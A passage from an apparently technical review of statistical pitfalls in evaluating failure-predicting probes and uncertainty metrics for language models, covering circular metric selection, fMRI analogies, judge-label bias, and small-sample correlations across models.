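Timing offers a way out. Nothing about the prompt can be a consequence of the attempt, so researchers can adjust for its length, wording and date without this risk. For the response, they can use only what was available before the failure began. De Negri and colleagues marked the token at which each loop started, set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of normal validation responses raised an alarm, and checked whether the first alarm came before the loop. The results for probes on unmodified activations differ far more than their AUROCs:

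| Model | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 0.999 | 66% | 25% |
| Llama | 0.999 | 59% | 34% |
| Mistral | 0.992 | 26% | 17% |

(The percentages cover only the loops that raised an alarm.)

This test does not fully remove the effect of length. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually start after a normal response would have ended, so a probe could raise alarms partly by tracking how long the response has been running. On prompts from sources absent from the probes' training data, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

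Computing the metric from the same number of initial tokens in every response, as Kirin did with the first 48, keeps length equal across attempts. Masoomi and colleagues used the first 20% of tokens, which is more text in a long response than in a short one. The 20% mark also can't be located until the response has ended.

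## Choosing the metric on the data that test it

Difficulty, length and wording create real but misleading associations in the data. Circular selection can also make a strong association appear where none exists. In circular selection, a researcher computes scores from every layer, attention head and token position, tries several formulas, and reports the strength of the best predictor on the same data used to choose it. For example, Miglani and colleagues' 0.842 came from the best of many layers, as they disclosed.

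### The best of 1,000 useless metrics

A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 1,024 heads, so applying even one formula to every head gives 1,024 candidate metrics.

Suppose a researcher has failure rates for 30 prompts and 1,000 metrics that have no relation to failure or to one another. On Fisher's scale, each metric's correlation with failure varies around zero with a standard error of 1/√27 = 0.192. The largest of 1,000 independent normal values, ignoring sign, lies on average 3.43 standard errors from zero. The best metric will therefore have a correlation of about

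|r| = tanh(3.43 × 0.192) = tanh(0.66) = 0.58

A correlation of 0.58 from 30 prompts has a p-value of 0.0008 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.78. Both assume the researcher chose the metric before seeing the data.

The same calculation gives the average size of the best correlation for other searches:

| Independent useless metrics | 30 prompts | 100 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
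| 1 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

Cutting the search from 1,000 metrics to 100 helps much less than raising the number of prompts from 30 to 100.

Real candidates resemble one another, since neighbouring layers hold similar activations, and this makes the search less harmful. If every pair of metrics correlates at ρ across prompts, and ρ is well above zero, the best one lies about

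0.80√ρ + 3.24√(1 − ρ)

standard errors from zero. The first term comes from what all the metrics share, which gives the researcher only one chance at a lucky match. The second comes from what is particular to each. With ρ = 0.5, the best of 1,000 correlates at about 0.50, and with ρ = 0.9 at about 0.33. That is still more than twice the 0.15 of a single useless metric.

Combining the best metrics makes the problem worse. If the researcher standardises the 1,000 independent metrics, flips signs so that all correlate positively with failure, and averages the 20 with the highest correlations, the average will correlate with failure at about 0.92. Each of the 20 correlates at only about 0.47, but averaging cancels most of their other noise and keeps the chance agreement with failure that got them selected.

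A search can also discard a metric that works. A metric with a true correlation of 0.4 would have an observed correlation above 0.58 in only about one sample in nine, so a useless metric will usually score higher.

### The same error in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. In the 2000s, many studies correlated this activity with people's personality or emotions. One study of 13 people reported a correlation of 0.88 between distress at social rejection and activity in a brain region. Another reported 0.96 for proneness to anxiety. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) argued that such correlations were higher than should be possible given the noise in scans and questionnaires.

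They found 55 articles of this kind and asked the researchers how they had computed their correlations. Of the 53 teams that answered, 28 had correlated the personality score with activity in each voxel, kept the voxels that correlated strongly, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. These analyses produced most of the implausibly high correlations.

Vul and colleagues then ran the procedure on pure noise, with 10 simulated people and 10,000 voxels. They kept the voxels that correlated positively at p < 0.01 and averaged their activity. The average correlated very highly with the personality score, and its scatter plot looked convincing. (They also offered, for $50, a list of stocks whose prices had correlated at −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island. They had searched 3,315 stocks over ten days.)

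Circular selection can also create false differences between groups. In one of the surveyed studies, activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while activity in another correlated at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the first region for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so random data could have produced the same pattern. The same problem arises when someone picks the attention head that best predicts failure separately for two language models, then finds that each head predicts failure only in the model it was picked for.

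Claims about which layer is best need similar care. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that the last layer was never the best in eight combinations of model and type of social bias. Both models have 12 layers, so even if all layers were equally good, the last one would never be the best in about half of such studies. The paper also reports that layer 1 or 2 was best in five of the eight combinations. This is stronger evidence, since equally good layers would produce that result less than 1% of the time if the combinations were independent.

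Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) found the error outside personality research too. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, they checked 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis. They did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or peripheral.

One of their demonstrations closely resembles a probing study. They chose voxels using all of the data, then trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. It identified both the kind of object a person was looking at and the task the person was doing with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they chose the voxels without using the test half, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about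 75% for the object, which was still significant. A researcher who picks a layer using all prompts and only then splits them to train and test a probe makes the same mistake.

### Whether selection creates an effect or exaggerates one

Defenders of the brain studies distinguished finding an effect from measuring its size. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), argued that testing every voxel is a valid, single-step way to find regions related to personality. On this view, the correlation reported for a region only describes a result that a strict test has already established. Nichols and Poline (2009), in a commentary on the Vul et al. paper that prompted this defense, called that paper's argument overstated.

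The defence is correct in principle, and Vul and colleagues accept that many of the relationships probably exist in a weaker form. But the defence works only if the first test is strict enough. The threshold in one prominent study was supposed to keep the false positive rate below one in a million per voxel, but Vul and colleagues redid the calculation and found that noise alone would pass it somewhere in the brain in nearly every scan.

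Even a correct first test can bias a later test on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, properly corrected for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B in the same data. The second test found a difference in 20 of 100 simulations, despite a nominal error rate of 5%, because the first comparison was more likely to select voxels in which noise had raised the response to A.

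Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. In the example with 30 prompts, only correlations above 0.67 are significant after a standard correction for 1,000 tests. A metric with a true correlation of 0.4 has about a 2% chance of passing, and if it passes, its published correlation will be at least 0.67. The correction keeps out most useless metrics, but the published correlations of metrics like this one will be far too high.

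Five researchers from both sides of the dispute later wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* together. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of an effect's size, but disagreed about whether to publish them with a warning. Nichols, one of the five, thought that circularity caused few false positives but many exaggerated estimates.

For failure prediction, the defence supports the modest claim that information about failure exists somewhere in the activations, but not a reported AUROC of 0.85. Anyone deciding whether to deploy a monitor needs to know how well the monitor works.

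### Probing a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They deliberately did not correct for testing many voxels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, with random weights instead of trained ones.

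The experiment passed 300 texts from IMDb film reviews through the random network and averaged the activations over each text. At every layer, it correlated each of the main directions of variation with the review's sentiment, positive or negative. Many correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment of reviews outside its training data better than guessing.

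These two results need different remedies. According to the paper, a correction for multiple comparisons should remove the correlations, because each is weak and the search tested many. The correction will not remove the probe's success, because that success is not due to chance. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so its activations still depend on whether a review contains "wonderful" or "terrible". The probe can therefore find sentiment in the activations even though the network was never trained.

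To test for what training adds, the paper compares the trained network with many randomised ones. It computes the same score T on the trained network and on B random networks, and then

p = (1 + number of random networks with a score of at least T) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is about 0.01 with B = 100 and 0.048 with B = 20, so even 20 random networks can give a significant result.

On 1,000 texts, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 random networks. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The test gave a positive result in Pythia-160m, another small model, where probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word representations that enter the first layer already explained about 45% of the variance.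 Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the last layers, the gap between trained and randomised layers was far larger than chance would produce.

A researcher could run the prompts and responses through a randomised copy of the model, train the same kind of probe on the resulting activations, and have it predict the original model's failures. If this probe does as well as one trained on the original model's activations, the text alone can explain the original probe's score. That would undermine any claim that the original probe detects something the model has learned, though it could still be useful for catching failures.

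*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test a low bar. A random network may scramble the text so badly that a trained one beats it just by preserving the words. In *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, Rubinov (2023) recommends testing a proposed discovery against benchmark models that include what researchers already know. For failure prediction, a comparable benchmark would include prompt difficulty and length.

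Comparing with random networks does not correct for selection either, unless the researcher repeats the search on each random network. The best of 32 trained layers has an unfair advantage over one fixed random layer.

### Choosing and testing on different prompts

Ordinary cross-validation gives an inflated score when it is also used to choose among layers. Suppose a researcher cross-validates a probe at each of 32 layers and reports the highest score. Each probe was tested on prompts outside its training data, but the researcher used the same test results to choose the layer. With 20 failures and 20 successes, the highest AUROC among 32 independent useless scores averages 0.69.

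Nested cross-validation puts the choice of layer inside the procedure:

1. Split the prompts into five parts and set one aside.
2. On the other four, run the whole search, using a second round of cross-validation to compare layers, heads and formulas.
3. Train the winner on those four parts and score it once on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the five parts and average the scores.

The average describes the search procedure rather than any one metric, because the search may pick a different metric each time. If it picks five different layers, that is a reason to doubt any claim about where in the model the signal lies.

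A simpler version is to choose the layer on training data and test it on separate datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 32 layers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) ranks every layer by cross-validation on labelled examples and combines probes from the best five. Ranking the layers takes about 30 seconds for 5,000 examples on one GPU, so computing time is no reason to choose the layer on the test set.

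Choosing a metric on separate data works poorly when those data differ from the test data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the general validation procedure chose layers 4 and 5 for two of ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and both probes did little better than chance on most tests at those layers. The main results instead use layers 22 and 36, which a different procedure selected. For one probe, moving from layer 5 to layer 36 raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.956 on one test but lowered it from 0.292 to 0.000 on another. The paper reports the early layers as controls, and readers could not judge the choice without them.

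Another useful check is whether the search improved on a random choice. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) replaced its chosen "critical" layers with a random set, and precision and recall in detecting the start of hallucinations were as good or better. The comparison used only one random set on one model, but it gives little reason to credit the selection method.

The cleanest test uses a locked metric, meaning that the researcher fixed its layer, features, threshold and formula before seeing the test data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that researchers can then explore the dataset used to choose the metric as much as they like, provided that they never return to it after looking at the test data. A researcher who adjusts the formula after a disappointing test needs a third dataset to test the new version.

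The test data must contain new prompts. Vul and colleagues suggested choosing voxels on half of each person's scans and testing them on the other half. In the joint paper, Nichols objects that both halves come from the same people, so they are not independent for claims about people in general. Similarly, if a useless metric happens to be high on the hardest of 30 prompts, it will probably be high again on new attempts at those prompts.

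Splitting a small dataset leaves too little data for choosing the metric and for testing it. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated unrelated variables and found that the correlations that reached significance by chance ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 data points, and from 0.2 to 0.25 with 100. Researchers who study models can more easily collect enough data, because running new prompts costs much less than scanning new people.

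A locked metric can also fail because the best layer to measure differs between kinds of questions. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), the best layer for detecting hallucinations just before the answer begins was typically 58% of the way through the model on trivia questions and 83% on medical ones. A poor result on a new kind of question may therefore mean that the locked layer was wrong for it. Finding out whether a different layer would work requires another search and another set of test prompts.

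### Significance tests that include the search

When new prompts are unavailable, a permutation test can show whether the best metric's correlation is higher than the search would find by chance. The researcher shuffles the failure rates among the prompts, reruns the entire search, and records the best correlation. After a thousand shuffles, the researcher computes the p-value with the same formula as for random networks. In the example with 30 prompts and 1,000 independent metrics, the best correlations from the shuffled data would centre on 0.58 and only 5% would exceed 0.67, so an observed 0.60 would be unremarkable.

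The researcher has to rerun the search on each shuffle of the failure rates, because testing only the winning metric again makes the correlation of 0.58 appear to have a p-value of 0.0008. Rerunning the search also accounts automatically for similarity among the candidate metrics, since shuffling the failure rates leaves the relations between the metrics intact.

The Bonferroni correction needs no shuffling and multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so with 1,000 tests, 0.0008 becomes 0.8. It is too strict when candidates are similar, because it counts near-copies as separate tests. A researcher who wants to list many predictive heads can instead control the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those declared significant.

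Neither method corrects the size of the selected correlation, and both account only for the choices the researcher counted. A formula that someone tried and abandoned is part of the search even if it is no longer in the code. Both methods also test only whether the metric and failure are related at all. Shuffling breaks the link between failure and prompt difficulty, so a metric that detects only difficulty can easily pass.

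None of these methods protects against repeated use of one public benchmark. Suppose 200 research groups each choose one useless metric in advance and test it once on the same 30 competition questions. Even though every group followed the rules, the best of the 200 metrics will correlate with failure at about 0.52 on average, and it is the one most likely to be published. Another group that repeats the test on the same questions will probably find the same correlation, because it is a coincidence specific to those questions. Testing the published metric on new questions would expose the coincidence. A larger benchmark would also help, because with 500 questions the best of the 200 would correlate at only about 0.13.

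## When the metric and the failure label share a source

A locked metric can predict the failure label well on new prompts for a reason unrelated to failure. This happens when the metric and the label depend on the same thing, such as response length, a judge model (a language model that grades answers) or a set of sampled answers. Testing on new prompts doesn't expose this shared bias, because it affects those prompts too.

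### Metrics that contain the outcome

In the simplest cases, the metric's formula includes the outcome. Suppose a model answers questions with two options and always picks the one it considers more probable. It fails exactly when it gives the right option a probability below 0.5. That probability therefore predicts failure with an AUROC of 1.00, but computing it requires the answer key, so it can't be used to predict failure on a new question.

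Success rates can cause the same problem. Suppose a researcher computes the success rate of each prompt and uses it to predict the outcomes of the same attempts. Even if every outcome is a coin toss, the AUROC is 0.875 with two attempts per prompt, because each success raises its own prompt's rate. With eight attempts it is still 0.70. Bulut avoided this by computing the success rate for each attempt from only the other attempts at the same problem.

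Computing the metric and the failure label from the same samples can also guarantee that they correlate. Suppose a researcher has no answer key and treats the most common of ten sampled answers to each question as correct. If six samples give that answer, the measured failure rate for the question is 40%, which is also the share of samples that disagree with the most common answer. A metric defined as that share would correlate perfectly with the measured failure rate, whatever the right answers are.

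### How label errors change AUROC

Even when the formulas are separate, the failure label usually contains errors. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how these errors affect AUROC. Suppose that, among responses that truly failed and among those that truly succeeded, the errors are unrelated to the metric. Their formula then simplifies to

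AUROC_measured = 0.5 + (AUROC_true − 0.5)(a + b − 1)

where a is the share of labelled failures that really failed and b is the share of labelled successes that really succeeded. The errors pull every metric towards 0.5 by the same factor, so on average the ranking of metrics stays the same.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the effect of labels that flip at random with probability p. The measured AUROC is the true AUROC times (1 − 2p), plus p, so flipping 10% of labels lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74. The formula assumes that failures and successes are equally common. If only 10% of responses fail, flipping 10% of the labels makes half of the labelled failures actual successes, and the measured AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.65.

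Labeling errors that correlate with the metric can bias AUROC in either direction. When the metric indicates confidence, the measured AUROC is too high if wrong answers tend to be labeled correct, and too low if right answers tend to be labeled wrong.

Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each are wrong. A labelling method marks all 50 wrong answers as failures, but also 20 of the 50 right ones. The first metric below flags 70% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, regardless of length. The other two use only length.

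| Metric | AUROC, true labels | 20 errors spread evenly | 20 errors all on long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Flags long answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Flags short answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

In the last column, a useless metric scores higher than the one that works. Long answers are more likely to be labelled wrong but no more likely to be wrong, so length is not an ordinary confounder here.

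### Word overlap favours metrics that track length

Many studies label an answer right or wrong by the words it shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common score, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, then takes the harmonic mean of the fractions of each text that the sequence covers. A typical rule counts any answer that scores below 0.3 as a failure. If the reference is a single word, a right answer of n words scores 2/(n + 1), so every right answer of six or more words fails. For example, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 against the reference "1813".

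Some metrics depend on length in the same way. For example, the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so it tends to shrink with each added token.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty metrics on four models and four question-answering datasets, changing only the labelling method. The seven methods used word overlap, text similarity or a judge model. Response length alone was competitive with the uncertainty metrics under most of the overlap and similarity labels, but ranked last under labels from judge models. The rankings of sequence probability, perplexity (which averages over tokens) and probes also changed with the labels.

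To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers. The two judge models agreed most closely with the raters. But all 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, and one of the judges was the larger Qwen2.5-72B, so the agreement may not hold for answers from other model families.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) applies a similar test to metrics that include several computed from activations. It used two models and three datasets, and replaced ROUGE-L labels with the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini. For metrics that needed several samples, it drew ten answers and labelled a separate one, so the metric and the label did not share samples. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google:

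| Metric | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank of the activations | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Eigenscore measures how consistent the activations are across sampled answers, and semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy ranked last of the five metrics with ROUGE-L labels and first with judge labels. Eigenscore had a correlation of 0.894 with response length, which explains why it did so well when the labels penalised length.

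The abstract reports drops of "up to 45.9%". That figure is perplexity's drop divided by its new score, (0.852 − 0.584)/0.584. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives 31.5%. One table in the paper divides by the new score and another by the original, so the same fall in Eigenscore's average, from 0.817 to 0.656, appears as 24.4% in the first and 19.7% in the second. Neither method accounts for guessing, which scores 0.5. On NQ-Open, perplexity's lead over guessing fell by 76% and Eigenscore's fell by 55%.

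The drops were so large because ROUGE-L rejected many answers that the judge accepted. On NQ-Open, ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of Mistral's answers and the judge accepted 39.0%, so ROUGE-L must have rejected at least 80% of the answers that the judge considered right. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, Eigenscore's average fell much less, from 0.760 to 0.694. For Llama, however, changing the labels raised the average AUROC of one entropy metric from 0.547 to 0.617.

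The evidence for the judge's labels is a human study in which three people rated each of 200 answers from Mistral. The raters considered 74% of the answers the judge marked wrong to be wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE-L marked wrong. Both methods caught 96% of the answers the raters considered wrong.

*The Illusion of Progress* says these 200 answers were chosen because the two methods disagreed on them, so the percentages do not show how often either method errs on ordinary answers. But the figures don't fit that description. If the methods had disagreed on every answer, only one of them would have caught each wrong answer, and they could not both have caught 96%.

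### Judge models can share mistakes with the metric

Santilli and colleagues recommend judge models, but warn that using the same model for the metric and the label could inflate the score. The same may happen if the two models are different but similar. If both have learned the same false fact, the model under test will state it confidently and the judge may mark it correct.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, and it is confident in 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Confidence has an AUROC of 0.70. If the judge shares half of the model's confident mistakes, it marks 10 wrong answers as right, and the measured AUROC rises to 0.79. If the judge instead marks 10 wrong answers as right at random, the measured AUROC falls to 0.67. The judge labels 90% of the answers correctly in both cases, so we can't tell the direction of the bias from its accuracy alone.

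A more accurate judge distorts the AUROC less. In *HALP* (2026), which predicts hallucinations from the activations of models that read images, GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. Three shared mistakes in the example above would raise the AUROC only from 0.70 to 0.72. But even a small error rate can matter when failures are rare. In one of *HALP*'s subject areas, only 5.85% of answers were labeled as hallucinations. If the judge wrongly failed 3% of the answers there, about half of the hallucination labels would be false.

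Percentage agreement can also sound better than it is, because two graders will often agree by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that 85% agreement on one benchmark corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. (Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) measured how automated labels distort comparisons between metrics. They first surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation. Sixty-one used automated labels, and only 14 of those checked the labels against human judgments.

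They then labelled 100 answers by hand in each of 12 combinations of model and question set, and computed the AUROC of seven metrics with human and automated labels. They graded the labelling methods by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. These are averages of their published results over the 12 combinations:

| Labelling method | Change in AUROC, best metric | Change in AUROC, worst metric |
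|---|---|---|
| Good (F1 above 0.7) | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Bad (F1 below 0.3) | −0.12 | +0.12 |

Ilia and Aziz emphasise that bad labels lower the scores of the best metrics most. Random label errors would do the same, since they pull a high AUROC down further than a low one. The last column is stronger evidence for shared bias, because the worst metric's average rose from 0.58 to 0.70 with bad labels, and random errors would have moved it towards 0.5.

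Choosing a judge with a high F1 reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. Even judges with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 differed in how closely the metric rankings based on their labels matched the ranking based on human labels. Ilia and Aziz therefore advise researchers to validate a judge on the task they will use it for, by comparing the metrics' scores under human and judge labels.

Relabelling the answers with a second judge is a weaker check, because both judges may make the same mistakes. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* replaced a Llama judge with a Qwen judge on three datasets. The judges' labels agreed strongly on two of them. On the third, which has long responses, Qwen labelled fewer answers as hallucinated, but the comparison between metrics remained stable. This is good evidence that the comparison did not depend on one judge's quirks.

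Shared mistakes are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. By Kish's formula, ten such judges provide as much information as about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reported an average correlation of 0.39, which made its nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

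*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide most between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of them with a strong model under test. Using another type of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between ordinary language models and models built specifically for grading.

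Pooling several judges' verdicts can also hide systematic disagreement between them. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), judges looked for the step where an AI agent went wrong. One group tended to pick early steps, while the other picked later ones and more often found no mistake. An early-warning metric would look better with the second group's labels.

These studies measure how often judges err together, but not how much a shared error inflates the AUROC of an internal metric. Such inflation is plausible and could be large when a judge works without a reference answer, but its usual size is still unclear.

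### Checking for a shared source

A researcher can look for shared bias in four steps:

1. **List what goes into the metric and the label.** The list should cover the response text and its length, the samples, the reference answers and every model involved, including small ones that compare meanings. It should also cover a probe's training labels. A probe trained on a judge's verdicts learns to predict the judge, mistakes included, and will score well when the same judge labels the test set. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on judge labels and another on ROUGE-L labels, so that readers could compare them under both.
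2. **Find a label that avoids the shared items.** For code, unit tests will often do. Otherwise, people can grade the answers without seeing the metric.
3. **Relabel a random sample.** Choosing only cases where two labelling methods disagree would exaggerate the error rate. With 200 responses, half of them failures, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±0.06.
4. **Recompute the association on that sample with both labels.** It also helps to compare the metric's values on correctly and wrongly labelled responses, separately for true failures and true successes. A clear difference means that the label errors are related to the metric.

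Researchers should choose the label before seeing the results. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed how much this choice can change a metric's ranking by picking, for each metric, the labelling method that favoured it most. The lowest token probability in a response then ranked among the top three metrics in 50% of cases, up from 12.5%. They recommend computing the AUROC separately for several judges and prompts and averaging the results. Using four judges roughly halved the random variation in the scores, but averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share.

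Human labels are not fully independent either. Santilli and colleagues told their raters to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge, so a wrong or incomplete reference would mislead both people and judges. This could matter for ambiguous questions, where a model may spread its probability over several valid answers but the reference lists only one. High entropy would then predict a labelling error.

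Both labels must also define failure the same way. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal to answer as a hallucination, while *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) counts it as truthful. With example answers in the prompt, Llama refused to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions. Its failure rate is 71% under the first definition and 52% under the second. A metric that mainly detects refusals, as Kazei's probe did, could look useful under one definition and harmful under the other.

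If nobody can relabel the data, checking for contradictions can reveal some errors without an answer key, because a model that affirms both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts the contradictions that several models share. This method misses cases where models consistently affirm the same false claim, which are the errors most likely to make a confident wrong answer look right to a judge.

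## Correlations across a small number of models

A study that compares five models has only five data points, and good labels, new test prompts and a metric fixed in advance do little to make up for that. The models are also rarely independent, because developers build new ones from old ones and train them in similar ways.

### How many models a correlation needs

Fisher's formula gives these 95% intervals for two observed correlations:

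| Observed correlation | 5 models | 10 models | 30 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.68 to 0.96 | −0.19 to 0.86 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
| 0.8 | −0.28 to 0.99 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.8 across five models is still compatible with a weak negative relation. The same correlation across ten models probably reflects a positive relation, but that relation could be anywhere from too weak to help anyone choose a model to strong enough to replace a benchmark.

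A study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant correlation when a real one of a given size exists. The number of models needed for 80% power is about

n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r)]²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. This gives 10 models if the true correlation is 0.8, 29 if it is 0.5, and 85 if it is 0.3.

Statistically significant correlations from small studies also tend to be too large, as Yarkoni argued about brain imaging. With five models, only correlations of at least 0.88 reach p < 0.05. If the true correlation is 0.5, a five-model study has roughly a 12% chance of finding one that large, and any that it finds will overstate the true correlation.

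One unusual model can create the whole correlation. Suppose nine models have mean entropies of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 and failure rates of 10%, 20% or 30%, with one model for each combination. Entropy and failure rate are uncorrelated across these nine. Adding a much weaker model with an entropy of 0.7 and a failure rate of 70% raises the correlation to 0.79, with a p-value of about 0.007. The rank correlation is only 0.29, and leaving out the tenth model returns both correlations to 0.

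The tenth model is a valid data point, and very weak models may have high entropy. But anyone choosing a model is probably choosing among the other nine, and entropy doesn't predict failure rates among those. A scatter plot with the models labeled would make this obvious, as would a table of the correlation with each model left out in turn.

### More prompts and rare failures

Testing each model on more prompts reduces the noise in its measured failure rate, but not the main source of error, which is the small number of models. Suppose true failure rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and correlate at 0.80 with a metric that has no measurement noise. With 100 prompts per model, a failure rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so about 80% of the variance in measured rates comes from true differences between models. The expected correlation falls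 to 0.80 × √0.8 ≈ 0.72. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is half a point and the expected correlation is back to about 0.80. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.80 runs from 0.34 to 0.95, and even a million prompts per model would not narrow it.

A shortage of failures causes a similar problem for claims about attempts. Suppose a model fails 4 of 30 attempts and a metric's AUROC is 0.80. The approximation for the standard error of an AUROC gives

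√[(0.0711 / 4) + (0.0267 / 26)] = 0.14

so the 95% interval runs from 0.53 to beyond 1, which is impossible and a sign that the approximation is breaking down. Almost all of the error comes from the first term, the one that contains the number of failures. Adding 270 successful attempts would lower the standard error only from 0.137 to 0.134. Collecting 40 failures in 300 attempts would lower it to 0.043. A study should therefore report its number of failures as prominently as its number of attempts.

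Rare failures also make models harder to compare. A model that fails 4 of 30 attempts could have a true failure rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%. As models improve, they fail less often on the same benchmark, which makes it harder to tell which of the best models is more reliable. Harder prompts produce more failures, but the results then apply to those prompts.

### Capability as a common cause

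Suppose overall capability correlates −0.8 with a metric and −0.9 with the failure rate. The metric and the failure rate will correlate at 0.72 even if the metric adds no information about failures beyond what capability provides. Researchers can control for benchmark accuracy or model size, but with ten models and one control variable, any partial correlation between −0.66 and 0.66 is compatible with zero. Researchers therefore usually can't tell from a study of that size whether the metric adds information.

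Capability can also play no causal role. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) studied model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour in order to test whether interpretability tools would reveal it. The study used 80 versions of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, each trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes or no to the description of a car. For each version, a language model guessed the rule from ten of the version's answers and the output of an interpretability tool. A second language model then applied the guess to 90 new descriptions.

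The guesses were more accurate for the more capable versions. For every tool that relied on a language model to guess the rule, accuracy had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.42 with general knowledge and chat quality. The correlation was just as strong in a control condition where the guesser saw only the ten answers and no tool output. All of those answers followed the rule, so the tested model's general abilities could not have affected the guess. The correlation therefore doesn't show that more capable models are easier to interpret.

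Wang and colleagues traced the correlation to the complexity of the rules. Complicated rules are harder to guess, and training a model to follow them damages its other abilities more. The analysis had already controlled for the number of levels in each rule's decision tree, but that was a poor measure of complexity, because some three-level rules depend on only one fact about the car. After the researchers controlled for how closely the best one-fact rule matched each hidden rule, none of the correlations remained significant.

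This kind of control is easy to run, and studies of failure prediction could copy it. If a metric computed from the activations correlates with failure rates across models, a researcher can check whether a measure that doesn't use the activations correlates just as well.

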